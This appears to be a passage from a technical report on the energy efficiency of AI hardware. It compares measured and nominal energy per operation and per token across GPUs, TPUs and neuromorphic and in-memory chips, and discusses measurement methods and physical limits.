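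Slowing a GPU too far wastes energy, as the least-energy calculation predicts. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs with power caps from 300 W to 600 W. A single reasoning request ran at about 48 tokens per second under every cap of 400 W or more. At 300 W, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1 and the whole system's energy per token rose to 2.5 times that at 400 W, because the server's fixed power draw was spread over far fewer tokens. But the best cap depends on the load. With four new requests arriving each second, the 300 W cap used the least energy per token, 1,167 mJ compared with 1,215 mJ at 400 W.

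In reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generate attempts and the GPUs that update the weights may have to wait for one another, so slowing one phase can keep both groups drawing power for longer. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts the energy used by waiting GPUs.

### Rated power and efficiency since 2020

NVIDIA has met demand for faster chips partly by letting each chip draw more power. It rates the server version of the A100 at 400 W, the H100 at 700 W and Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, at up to 1,400 W. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives 1,000 W for the B200. Dividing Epoch AI's peak speeds by these ratings gives the nominal efficiency of each generation.

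| Chip (year) | Rated power | Peak 16-bit speed, matrix circuits | FLOP/s per watt | Energy per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 0.8 × 10^12 | 1.3 pJ |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.7 pJ |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.2 × 10^12 | 0.45 pJ |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^12 | 0.56 pJ |

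From the A100 to the B200, peak speed rose sevenfold and power rose by a factor of 2.5. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 2.8, or about 30% a year. Blackwell Ultra is less efficient than the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, at least on paper, because NVIDIA built it for narrower formats.

Across all makers the trend is somewhat faster. In October 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the energy efficiency of leading chips was improving by 40% a year, doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% in 2026. The most efficient chip in the 2024 comparison was Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, well ahead of the H100. The MTIA's peak speed is less than a fifth of the H100's, which implies a rated power below 100 W. For whole machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

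Epoch AI estimates that smaller number formats and the matrix circuits that handle them account for about half of the improvement in speed since they appeared. On matrix circuits, average speeds were about 6 times those of ordinary fp32 arithmetic for tf32, 11 times for 16-bit formats and 13 times for int8. Epoch AI does not estimate their share of the improvement in energy efficiency. Its earlier analysis, from 2023, measured the main speed trend in ordinary fp32 and found that the efficiency of machine-learning GPUs grew by only about 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years. The gap between 26% and 40% may partly reflect the move to 16-bit matrix arithmetic, although the two analyses also cover different chips.

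Gains from narrower number formats are limited, because a number needs at least one bit and models lose accuracy well before that point. Further progress will then depend on reducing the energy that the circuits themselves use.

### How far efficiency can still rise

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10^−21 J at 27 °C. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^−21 J, which is kT without the ln 2. The H100's nominal 0.7 pJ per FLOP is about 240 million times the Landauer limit. A 16-bit operation erases many bits, but far fewer than 240 million, so conventional chips will reach other limits long before this one.

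Ho and colleagues tried to estimate those nearer limits for CMOS, the transistor technology behind practically all digital chips. They considered a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic and added up two costs per operation: switching transistors and charging the wires between them. For each input they set a lowest and a highest plausible value:

- energy to switch one transistor reliably: 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J
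- transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation: 30 to 3,000
- average wire length: 12.5 to 190 nm
- wire capacitance: between a tenth of today's value and today's value
- supply voltage: 0.1 to 0.6 V

They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that assumption, energy efficiency could improve about 207-fold over the H100. The standard deviation is a factor of five either way, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

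At 40% a year, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years from the H100's release in 2022, or 11 to 21 years across the wider range. On these numbers, physical limits alone would not end the trend before the 2030s.

Much of the headroom, though, depends on voltages and wires improving beyond what the industry expects. The industry roadmap projects 0.6 V, the top of the voltage range, and shows the spacing of transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. If voltage, wire length and wire capacitance all stay at the unfavourable ends of their ranges and each operation charges 300 wires, the middle of the range for that number, the gain over the H100 is only about 11-fold. Most of that gain would come from removing control circuitry, which makes a chip less flexible, and little from better transistors.

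The conversion between number formats could be wrong in the other direction. Today's GPUs typically run twice as fast at the same rated power when the number of bits halves, which suggests that energy per operation grows in proportion to the number of bits. If so, the same 4-bit limit would leave four times as much room for 16-bit arithmetic.

The estimate also leaves out the energy used to fetch data from outside the arithmetic units, which is most of the energy used when a model generates text for a few users. It covers only irreversible digital logic with separate memory. Reversible circuits, which recover part of their switching energy instead of turning it all into heat, could in principle be more efficient, as could analogue chips and chips that compute inside their memory.

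## Measured energy use of GPUs and TPUs

The H100's nominal 0.7 pJ per operation is its rated power divided by its peak speed, both taken from the data sheet. Working machines use more energy per operation, partly because chips rarely reach their peak speed and partly because the rest of the server and the building also draw power. Measured figures therefore depend heavily on whether they cover the chip, the server or the whole building.

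### From the chip's counter to the site's meter

| Point of measurement | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's own sensor | The GPU card, including its memory | Processors, fans, storage, power-supply losses |
| Processor's own counters | Ordinary processors and their memory | GPUs and everything else in the server |
| Server's power supplies | The whole server | Network switches, other servers, cooling of the building |
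| Rack's power unit | Everything plugged into the rack | Building cooling, conversion losses before the rack |
| Site's grid connection | The whole facility | Nothing, but it can't separate one job from another |

*Where Does the Energy Go?* combined several power measurements on a server with two Blackwell GPUs. The test software read the GPU and processor counters ten times a second and the server's total power once a second. The difference between the total and the counter readings is the power used by fans, storage drives and the main board, plus the losses in the power supplies and voltage converters.

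A server can draw much more power than its component counters measure. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s. When the server was idle, the GPU, processor and memory counters missed 783 W, more than the rated power of one H100. They missed 941 W during a stress test of the processors and memory, so adding a fixed allowance to the counter readings does not fully correct them.

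Kocher and colleagues also checked CodeCarbon, a popular tool for estimating software emissions. It counts 3 W for every 8 GB of memory, which came to 750 W on this server, but the memory drew only 12 W. CodeCarbon also omits fans and conversion losses. The two errors nearly cancelled, and its total was about 10% below the meter's.

### How accurate the chip's own readings are

Most recent NVIDIA cards measure current by passing it through a resistor with a very small, known resistance and measuring the voltage across it. NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5 W. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked the readings from those on their own bench against an external sensor that took 5,000 readings a second. The error was a percentage of the power drawn rather than a fixed wattage. It was usually within 5%, which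 is 35 W for a card drawing 700 W. This percentage error comes mainly from small manufacturing differences between resistors and stays almost constant for any one card. Two jobs on the same card are therefore easy to compare, but small measured differences between cards may be due to sensor error.

Timing errors can be much larger. Yang and colleagues ran a program that switched a GPU between high and low power at regular intervals to infer the period each reading averaged. The A100 and H100 update their instantaneous power reading every 100 milliseconds (ms), but each reading covers only the last 25 ms, so three quarters of the running time goes unrecorded. On an A100, the reported power for the same short piece of code ranged from 80 W to 200 W, depending on when the samples fell.

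They then measured the energy of nine ordinary programs on an RTX 3090 (a gaming card) and an A100. Uncorrected readings from a single run were off by 39% on average. The error fell to about 5% when they repeated each program for several seconds, discarded the start-up readings and, on the A100, added short delays so that the samples fell on different parts of the work. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the resistor.

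Power readings were worse on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Its "instant" GPU power reading included the CPU's power and missed 80% of the GPU's running time.

Later work has found ways around some of these problems. NVIDIA's drivers also keep a running total of energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this total as its main measure because power readings averaged over a second blur short bursts of work. Instantaneous power readings still update only about ten times a second, and *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers have had to make short tests several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings. AMD's MI250X updates its energy total every millisecond, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026). But that total covers both processor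 dies in the package, and AMD doesn't document the period over which it averages power.

The software that collects the readings also affects their accuracy. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 small image models on one H100 and logged its power with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool. They requested ten samples a second, but in 39% of epochs (passes through the training data), which lasted 11.8 seconds on average, they got ten or fewer in total. The logged energy per epoch correlated at only 0.64 with the external meter. In a follow-up test that read the card through NVML, the library underlying nvidia-smi, the correlation was 0.99. Over complete training runs, the nvidia-smi readings also reached 0.99, but they were still too low, typically by 8 Wh for a 67 Wh run.

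For a training run that lasts weeks, the gaps between samples should matter little unless the training steps are synchronized with the sampling. An error of a few percent per card remains, though some of it should cancel across thousands of cards. Accounting for the power that the counters don't measure requires a larger correction.

### An eight-GPU server in training

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the power drawn by an eight-H100 server at the rack's power unit. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW, of which the eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW. They trained ResNet, an image classifier, at two batch sizes, and trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about pictures. They also ran stress tests for comparison.

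| Workload | Median server power | Time GPUs were busy | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| ResNet, batches of 512 images | 4.68 kW | 36% | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| ResNet, batches of 4,096 images | 6.26 kW | 77% | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.92 kW | 93% | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 100% | 1 hour | 8 kWh |
| Stress test, GPUs and processors | 8.43 kW | 100% | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

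The server drew at most 8.48 kW in any test, 17% below its rating. The Llama run peaked at 8.42 kW, so a real training job can come close to the most this server will draw.

Both of the usual shortcuts for estimating such a server's power would have been inaccurate for the Llama run. Multiplying eight GPUs by 700 W gives 5.6 kW, which is 29% below the run's median, while the server's rating is 29% above it. The median works out to 990 W per GPU. In the European Commission's Model H example, where H100s ran at 50% utilisation, using 990 W instead of 700 W would raise the energy per useful FLOP from 1.4 pJ to 2.0 pJ, excluding building cooling.

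Both ResNet runs made 200 passes through the same images. With larger batches, the server drew about a third more power but finished in a fifth of the time, so it used a quarter of the energy.

These figures come from a single server. Latif and colleagues note that processors, memory and fans differ between vendors, and that direct liquid cooling of the chips would reduce fan power.

### How power changes during a job

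Power readings taken once a minute miss most of what happens within a training step. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) took ten readings a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States. Each of their servers has four H100s and two CPUs, with a combined power rating of 3.52 kW. The readings came from the chips' own counters, so they exclude fans and power-supply losses. By this measure, an idle server drew about 420 W.

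They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 to 16 servers at a time. Power rose for about three minutes while the model loaded, then fluctuated rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data. The swings grew with the number of servers because all the GPUs work in step. When they trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 servers, total power fluctuated between about 12 kW and 48 kW. The widest swings came when training paused to test the model by generating images.

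The fine-tuning task used roughly 2.8 times as much energy on sixteen servers as on two. Average power grew in proportion to the number of servers, but sixteen servers finished the task only 2.9 times as fast as two, mainly because training with larger combined batches took more passes through the data to reach the same quality.

During inference with Llama 3 70B, a server's power draw levelled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of its rating, once requests reached 25 per second. Output kept growing at much higher request rates, so above 25 requests per second power draw was a poor guide to how much work the server was doing.

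Vercellino and colleagues then used these profiles to simulate a year at two sites. A site with 10 MW of rated computing equipment, running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs, never drew more than about 7.3 MW, even with every server busy. A 1 MW inference site peaked at 0.8 MW. Both figures exclude cooling.

The 73% peak probably understates what a well-tuned training site would draw. The fine-tuning runs processed one example per GPU at a time and kept moving data between the GPUs and the servers' main memory, which left the GPUs waiting. Vercellino and colleagues cite an earlier study of cloud data centres that found only about 3% spare power capacity during training, because the GPUs reach their peaks together, compared with about 21% during inference.

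### Inference across 1,858 configurations

In the widest recent comparison, Chung and colleagues measured the energy used for inference by 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs, varying the batch size and the number of GPUs to get 1,858 configurations. The seven tasks were solving science problems, text conversation, completing code, chatting about images, chatting about videos, generating images and generating videos. For the language models, they waited until the GPU was serving a full batch and divided the energy used from then on by the number of tokens generated. They counted only GPU energy. They cite estimates that AI chips account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's power, so a whole facility would use roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much energy as the GPUs alone.

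When a model reasoned at length before answering a science problem, its response used an average of 4,625 J, about 25 times the 184 J average for a conversational reply. The reasoning responses were about ten times longer, at 6,988 tokens compared with 717. Each token also took more energy because long responses fill the GPU's memory with keys and values, leaving room for fewer users at once.

Qwen 3 32B can run with or without reasoning, which allows a comparison within a single model. One B200 could serve 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning tasks. Reasoning used 2.1 times as much energy per token and produced responses 11 times as long, raising the energy per response from 95 J to 2,192 J.

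Adding images to a language model's input multiplied the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. In one small model, the server's CPUs couldn't prepare images fast enough to keep the GPU busy, so a faster GPU would have been idle for more of the time.

Generating one video took between 26 kJ and 1.16 MJ, usually 10 to 100 times as much energy as generating an image and sometimes more. Parameter count was a poor predictor of energy use for these models. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion, largely because it refined each image in 50 steps instead of 28.

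Total parameter count is also an unreliable guide to energy use for mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter version. But the inactive parameters still take up memory. The 235-billion-parameter version, with 22 billion active, used more energy than the dense 32-billion model because it had to be spread over more GPUs.

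Chung and colleagues compared the two GPUs by setting a limit on how long users would wait and finding each GPU's lowest-energy configuration within that limit.

| Task | B200 used less energy | Median change from H100 to B200 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 63 of 72 comparisons | 35% less | 82% less to 53% more |
| Generating images | 18 of 21 | 15% less | 23% less to 4% more |
| Generating videos | 11 of 14 | 4% less | 8% less to 6% more |

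The rated power and peak 16-bit speed of the two chips imply an energy saving of about 36%, very close to the median saving for language models. The match is partly luck, because generating text depends more on memory than on peak arithmetic speed. Savings also vary so widely that the ratings would be little help in predicting any single case.

The H100 compared best with the B200 when tokens had to arrive quickly. With a limit of 50 ms between tokens, one reasoning model used 53% more energy on one B200 than on two H100s. The two H100s split the work and could serve 128 users within the limit, while the B200 could serve only 64.

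Adding GPUs at the same batch size nearly always increased energy use, because the GPUs spend time communicating and each one does less work. Extra GPUs can still save energy by making room for more users. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B barely fits on one H100, which limited the batch to 64. Two H100s could handle a batch of 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%.

Chung and colleagues attribute most of these differences to static power, which a GPU draws even while it waits for memory, other GPUs or the server's processors. Larger batches reduce this idle time, but memory capacity and acceptable response times limit the batch size.

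The account fits the measurements well, but the measurements also depend on the software of the time. For instance, the 8-bit version of one very large Qwen model used more energy than the 16-bit version at every batch size, because the serving software couldn't divide the 8-bit model's work evenly among the GPUs.

### A prompt to Gemini

Deployed services also keep spare machines running for busy periods, which laboratory tests don't capture. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes these machines and estimates that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh, or 864 J. A narrower estimate that counted only the active AI chips gave 0.10 Wh, or 360 J.

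In Google's breakdown of the 0.24 Wh, the active AI chips account for 58%, or about 0.14 Wh. The servers' ordinary processors and memory take about 25%, idle machines kept ready take 10%, and data centre overhead takes 8%. Together, everything outside the active chips uses about 0.10 Wh. The breakdown attributes more energy to the chips than the narrower, chip-only estimate does, so the two estimates differ in more than the equipment they cover. Using the chip-only estimate for the whole service would understate its energy use by a factor of 2.4.

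The median describes a typical prompt but isn't suited to calculating total energy use. If a small share of prompts use far more energy than the rest, as reasoning tasks did in the tests by Chung and colleagues, the average is well above the median. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts would then underestimate the service's total energy use.

The difference between Google's 360 J and the 184 J that Chung and colleagues found for conversation isn't evidence that TPUs use more energy than GPUs, even though both figures count only the AI chips and Google runs Gemini largely on TPUs. Google's figure is a median over real prompts to its own models, while the other is an average over openly available models, each in its most efficient configuration. Larger models or longer responses could account for the entire gap.

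A fair comparison would run the same model on a GPU and a TPU, with the same limit on response time, and count the energy used by the same parts of each system. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, applies common rules to different makers' machines, but Chung and colleagues object that it covers only a small set of models and tasks. They also criticise Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, which tests every model with a batch size of one and so gives energy figures far above those of a busy service.

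### Makers' claims and measured efficiency

A maker's figure for operations per watt normally divides peak speed by rated power. Real chips fall short of both, and the two shortfalls can be combined:

energy per useful operation = nominal energy × (share of rated power drawn ÷ utilisation)

If power fell in step with utilisation, the ratio in brackets would stay at 1 and the maker's figure would hold. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, show how far it can drift. They trained small language models on six different GPUs, in almost 3,000 runs with batch sizes from 1 to 128. (MFU stands for model FLOPs utilisation.) On the A100 the averages were:

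| Batch size | Power | Utilisation | Energy per useful operation, relative to nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 307 W | 28.1% | about 2.7 times |
| 1 | 189 W | 0.4% | about 120 times |

The last column uses the 400 W rating of the server version. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 128 multiplied utilisation by 36 to 72 across the six GPUs but at most doubled their power. Enskat and Wiesner used a plain implementation of one step in the models instead of the faster versions that production systems normally use, so a well-tuned training run should do better than 28%.

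For a given card, number format and batch size, power rose almost linearly with utilisation. Lines fitted separately to each combination matched the measured power to within about 1% on average, while a single line per card was off by about 10%.

A manufacturer's efficiency figure for the same chip depends on the number format and whether sparsity is counted. Counting sparsity doubles the H100's nominal 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, and switching to 8-bit numbers doubles it again to 5.7 × 10^12. The last figure applies only to a model that works acceptably with 8-bit numbers and has zeros in the pattern the chip can skip. Comparing a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 8-bit speed likewise overstates the hardware improvement, because part of the gain comes from the format.

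For inference, makers can also quote tokens per second per watt, the inverse of energy per token. This figure is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it still depends on the model, the length of the responses and how long users are willing to wait. A maker can measure it with a very large batch, which gives the best result, while an operator whose users expect quick replies has to run a smaller one.

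The "GPU utilisation" reading in a card's software is a poor measure of how much useful work the GPU does, since it records only how much of the time the GPU was running anything at all. On AMD's MI210, Enskat and Wiesner found that the reading stayed at 100% at every batch size, while utilisation measured by useful operations ranged from 1.2% to 44.3%. The card's power only roughly doubled, from 72 W to 148 W.

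## Measured energy use of neuromorphic and in-memory chips

When a GPU writes text for one user at a time, it uses nearly all its energy to fetch weights from memory. Neuromorphic and in-memory chips are designed to avoid this. Neuromorphic chips keep memory beside many small neuron-like units and do most of their work only when a signal arrives. In-memory chips multiply numbers inside the memory that stores them. Researchers have reported energy savings over GPUs of about twofold to several hundredfold, and much of that variation comes from which GPU they chose and how they ran it.

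### Computing on events

In the most common neuromorphic design, each unit keeps a running total that decays slightly at every time step. When the total passes a threshold, the unit sends a short message, called a spike, to the units it connects to, and resets its total. Each connection, or synapse, has a weight. When a spike arrives, the chip looks up the weight and adds it to the receiving unit's total. This look-up and addition is a synaptic event. The energy for a task is roughly

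E = P_idle × T + N_events × E_event + N_updates × E_update

where T is the running time and the last term covers the regular updates of the running totals.

A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights. A GPU normally multiplies by all of them, even when most of the inputs are zero. A neuromorphic chip uses only the weights of inputs that spike, so if 5% spike in a time step, it handles 50,000 events. But a spiking network often needs many time steps to reach an answer, and after 20 steps at that rate it has also handled a million events.

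Spikes save nothing on a chip that can't skip the silent connections. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a spiking language model with 194 million parameters that ran on an ordinary gaming GPU. It used about 2.8 J per token, compared with 0.9 J for a GPT-2 model of similar size, because it took four times as long. (Both figures are rough, since they rest on a single power reading after each run.)

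Intel's research chip Loihi 2 can skip calculations for inactive units. Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026), in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, used it to rebuild images from as few small patterns as possible. Each unit represents one pattern at one position, and active units suppress others whose patterns overlap with theirs. After 1,000 rounds, only a few units remain active. The setting λ determines how strong a unit's total signal must be to count as active.

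Raising λ from 0.15 to 1.5 cut Loihi 2's energy per image by 26% to 53% in the four configurations that Kasenbacher and colleagues list. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the same change altered energy per image by −11% to +15%. This is good evidence that sparser activity lowers energy use on Loihi 2 but not on the GPU.

The GPU was still 2 to 55 times faster in all of those configurations. Loihi 2 used 4 to 88 times less dynamic energy (power above idle multiplied by running time), but this measure favours the slower chip because it leaves out idle power. In the least favourable case, Loihi 2 took 5.5 seconds and used 3.5 J, while the GPU took 0.1 seconds and used 15.1 J. If, for illustration, the Loihi 2 system idled at 1 W and the GPU at 20 W, counting idle power would shrink Loihi 2's advantage from 4.4-fold to 1.9-fold. Loihi 2's images were also often less accurate, probably because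 its whole-number arithmetic rounds off many small interactions.

### A language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips

The energy use of a large model depends on many chips working together, and Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, measured how much that adds. They adapted a language model with 370 million parameters that doesn't use matrix multiplication. Nearly every weight is −c, 0 or +c, so the chip subtracts, skips or adds each input. About 35% of these weights are zero. Instead of a KV cache, the model carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, so the energy per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

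The model has 24 identical blocks, and each fits on one chip. Abreu and colleagues first estimated the model's power by running one block on one chip. When the model generates text, a token passes through the blocks one after another, so only one chip is busy at a time. The estimate was therefore the dynamic power of one chip plus the static power of 24. The team then ran all 24 blocks on 24 linked chips and measured the power directly.

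| | One chip, scaled up | 24 chips, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text: speed | 71.3 tokens/s | 41.5 tokens/s |
| Generating text: energy per token | 59 mJ | 405 mJ |
| Reading a prompt: speed | 13,965 tokens/s | 6,632 tokens/s |
| Reading a prompt: energy per token | 2.8 mJ | 3.7 mJ |

For generation, the 24-chip system used 405 mJ, almost seven times the estimate. Slower running accounts for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of four comes from higher power, which works out at about 17 W instead of the 4 W that the estimate implies. The estimate ignored the links between chips. Abreu and colleagues expect further tuning to bring the measured energy close to the estimate.

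Abreu and colleagues compared the model on Loihi 2 with two language models of 400 and 500 million parameters on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. The Jetson used between 719 mJ and about 1.2 J per generated token, roughly two to three times as much as Loihi 2. But the 500-million-parameter model, from the Qwen family, averaged 51.1% on six language tests, while the model on Loihi 2 had a baseline score of 39.6%. They attribute the gap to training and expect Qwen's training procedure to close it.

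Loihi 2's advantage looks much larger against a data-centre GPU serving one user. An H100 running the same 370-million-parameter model this way took about 10 J per token, some 25 times as much as Loihi 2, but it was badly underused, producing only 13 tokens a second at about 135 W. Chung and colleagues measured 0.209 J per token for Qwen 3 32B on a busy B200, half of what Loihi 2 used, for a model with 86 times as many parameters. When the H100 read a 16,000-token prompt, which gave it plenty of work to do in parallel, it used 0.9 mJ per token to Loihi 2's 3.7 mJ.

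Loihi 2's figures also leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Abreu and colleagues estimate that the output layer needs another seven chips.

### Multiplying inside the memory

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, the ease with which current flows through it. The cells sit where the rows and columns of a grid of wires cross. To multiply, the chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell equals its conductance times its voltage, and the currents in a column add up on the shared wire:

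I_j = Σ G_ij × V_i

A grid of 256 by 256 cells thus does 65,536 multiply-adds in one step without moving a weight.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip needs converters that turn numbers into voltages on the way in and currents into numbers on the way out. If an output converter uses 2 pJ per reading, an illustrative figure, and each reading covers a column of 256 multiply-adds, or 512 operations, the converter uses only 0.004 pJ per operation. But many designs feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time and split each weight across two columns, which takes 16 readings instead of one. That raises the converter's energy to 0.06 pJ per operation, about half of the 0.12 pJ that Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated for digital 8-bit arithmetic. Longer columns would spread each reading over more operations, but the sums would span a wider range and require finer readings. Each extra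 bit of resolution at least roughly doubles a converter's energy.

Noise also increases energy use. Heat makes the currents fluctuate, and averaging n readings reduces random error only by a factor of the square root of n. Halving the error, which adds one bit of precision, therefore takes four times as many readings and about four times the energy. Averaging doesn't correct cells whose conductance was slightly wrong from the start or has drifted since, so developers have to reprogram those cells or train the model to tolerate the errors. Many types of analogue cell are also slow to write and wear out, so they are poorly suited to storing a KV cache that changes with every token.

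Digital chips avoid the converters and the noise by placing ordinary arithmetic circuits in or right next to the memory. IBM's NorthPole, a research prototype, has 256 cores, each with its own memory and multipliers, and the chip has 224 MB of memory in total. It borrows ideas from the brain but doesn't use spikes. Once the weights and the KV cache are loaded, they stay on the chip.

Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards drew 672 W and produced 28,356 tokens per second for 28 users, or 24 mJ per token. The same model on GPUs gave three quite different comparisons:

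| GPU and number of users | GPU energy per token | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 1 user | 1,720 mJ | 73 times |
| H100, 16 users | 209 mJ | 8.8 times |
| L4, 64 users | 52 mJ | 2.2 times |

IBM's headline figure of 73 comes from the setting in which the H100 answers fastest, though NorthPole was faster still. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure GPU power at each batch size, so they assumed the H100 drew its full 700 W even with one user, when it probably drew far less. They acknowledge that this may understate the GPUs' efficiency. NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers throughout, while the GPUs combined 4-bit weights with 16-bit inputs, and NorthPole's figure excludes the server around the cards.

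IBM's next study included the servers in its power measurement. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards in six servers. The system drew 10.0 kW and generated 10,341 tokens per second, or 0.97 J per token, about 40 times the figure for the smaller model. One reason is that the six servers draw 615 W each when idle, or 3.7 kW in total. Idle cards are probably another reason. A conversation can have only one token in progress at a time, so 28 users can keep only about a third of the 84 cards busy.

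The B200 used about a fifth as much energy per token as NorthPole, on a model four times as large. Doubling the B200's figure to cover the rest of a data centre still leaves it at less than half of NorthPole's. However, the B200 is a much newer chip, and NorthPole gave each user a token every 2.8 ms. GPUs generate tokens more slowly for each user when they serve large batches. The L4, for example, took 46 ms per token with 64 users.

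### The choice of baseline

A classifier of spoken digits shows how much the GPU's batch size matters. Shoesmith, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications*, trained small spiking networks on GPUs and moved them to Loihi 2 with almost no loss of accuracy. They ran the same networks on a Jetson Orin Nano. For a network with 256 hidden units, the energy per spoken digit was:

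| Jetson batch size | Energy counted | Jetson | Loihi 2 | Loihi 2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total | 82.3 mJ | 0.19 mJ | about 430 times |
| 1 | Dynamic | 23.8 mJ | 0.11 mJ | about 220 times |
| 128 | Total | 3.7 mJ | 0.19 mJ | about 19 times |
| 128 | Dynamic | 1.9 mJ | 0.11 mJ | about 17 times |

When processing one sample at a time, the Jetson spent most of its time launching small programs. It needed three launches for every millisecond of simulated time, and each took about 10 microseconds. Processing samples in batches of 128 shared those launches among them but raised the time per answer from 26 ms to 103 ms, compared with 2.3 ms on Loihi 2.

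The fair row to compare depends on the use. For a data centre with many callers, it is the batch of 128. A voice-controlled device serves one person, so it can't wait for 128 samples. It also listens all day, so its idle power matters far more than the energy of each classification. The difference between total and dynamic energy implies idle power of about 34 mW for Loihi 2 and 2.3 W for the Jetson. If each classified one word per second and stayed on in between, Loihi 2 would use about 34 mJ per word and the Jetson about 2.3 J, roughly 70 times as much.

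Even the 19-fold figure somewhat overstates Loihi 2's advantage. The Jetson computed with 32-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit ones. Loihi 2 also processed a single sample repeatedly from its own memory, so it did not have to load new data.

Idle power alone can nearly cancel a chip's energy advantage. SpiNNaker2, a chip from Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processor cores, each with its own memory and a circuit for matrix multiplication. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) compares training a spiking network to recognise spoken keywords on SpiNNaker2 and on a V100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2017. Training took just under two hours on the V100 and 500 hours on SpiNNaker2, partly because SpiNNaker2 handled one example at a time while the GPU handled 100.

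They report that SpiNNaker2 used eight times less energy. The job occupied only 12 of its 152 cores, so they charged it 7.9% of the chip's idle power, and they charged the V100 27% of its own. Their measurements support two other answers as well:

| Idle power counted | V100 | SpiNNaker2 | SpiNNaker2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 335 kJ | 11 kJ | 30 times |
| In proportion to the share of the chip in use | 419 kJ | 52 kJ | 8 times |
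| All | 646 kJ | 525 kJ | 1.2 times |

The middle row applies if other jobs fill the rest of both chips. If the chips run nothing else, the operator pays for the energy in the last row.

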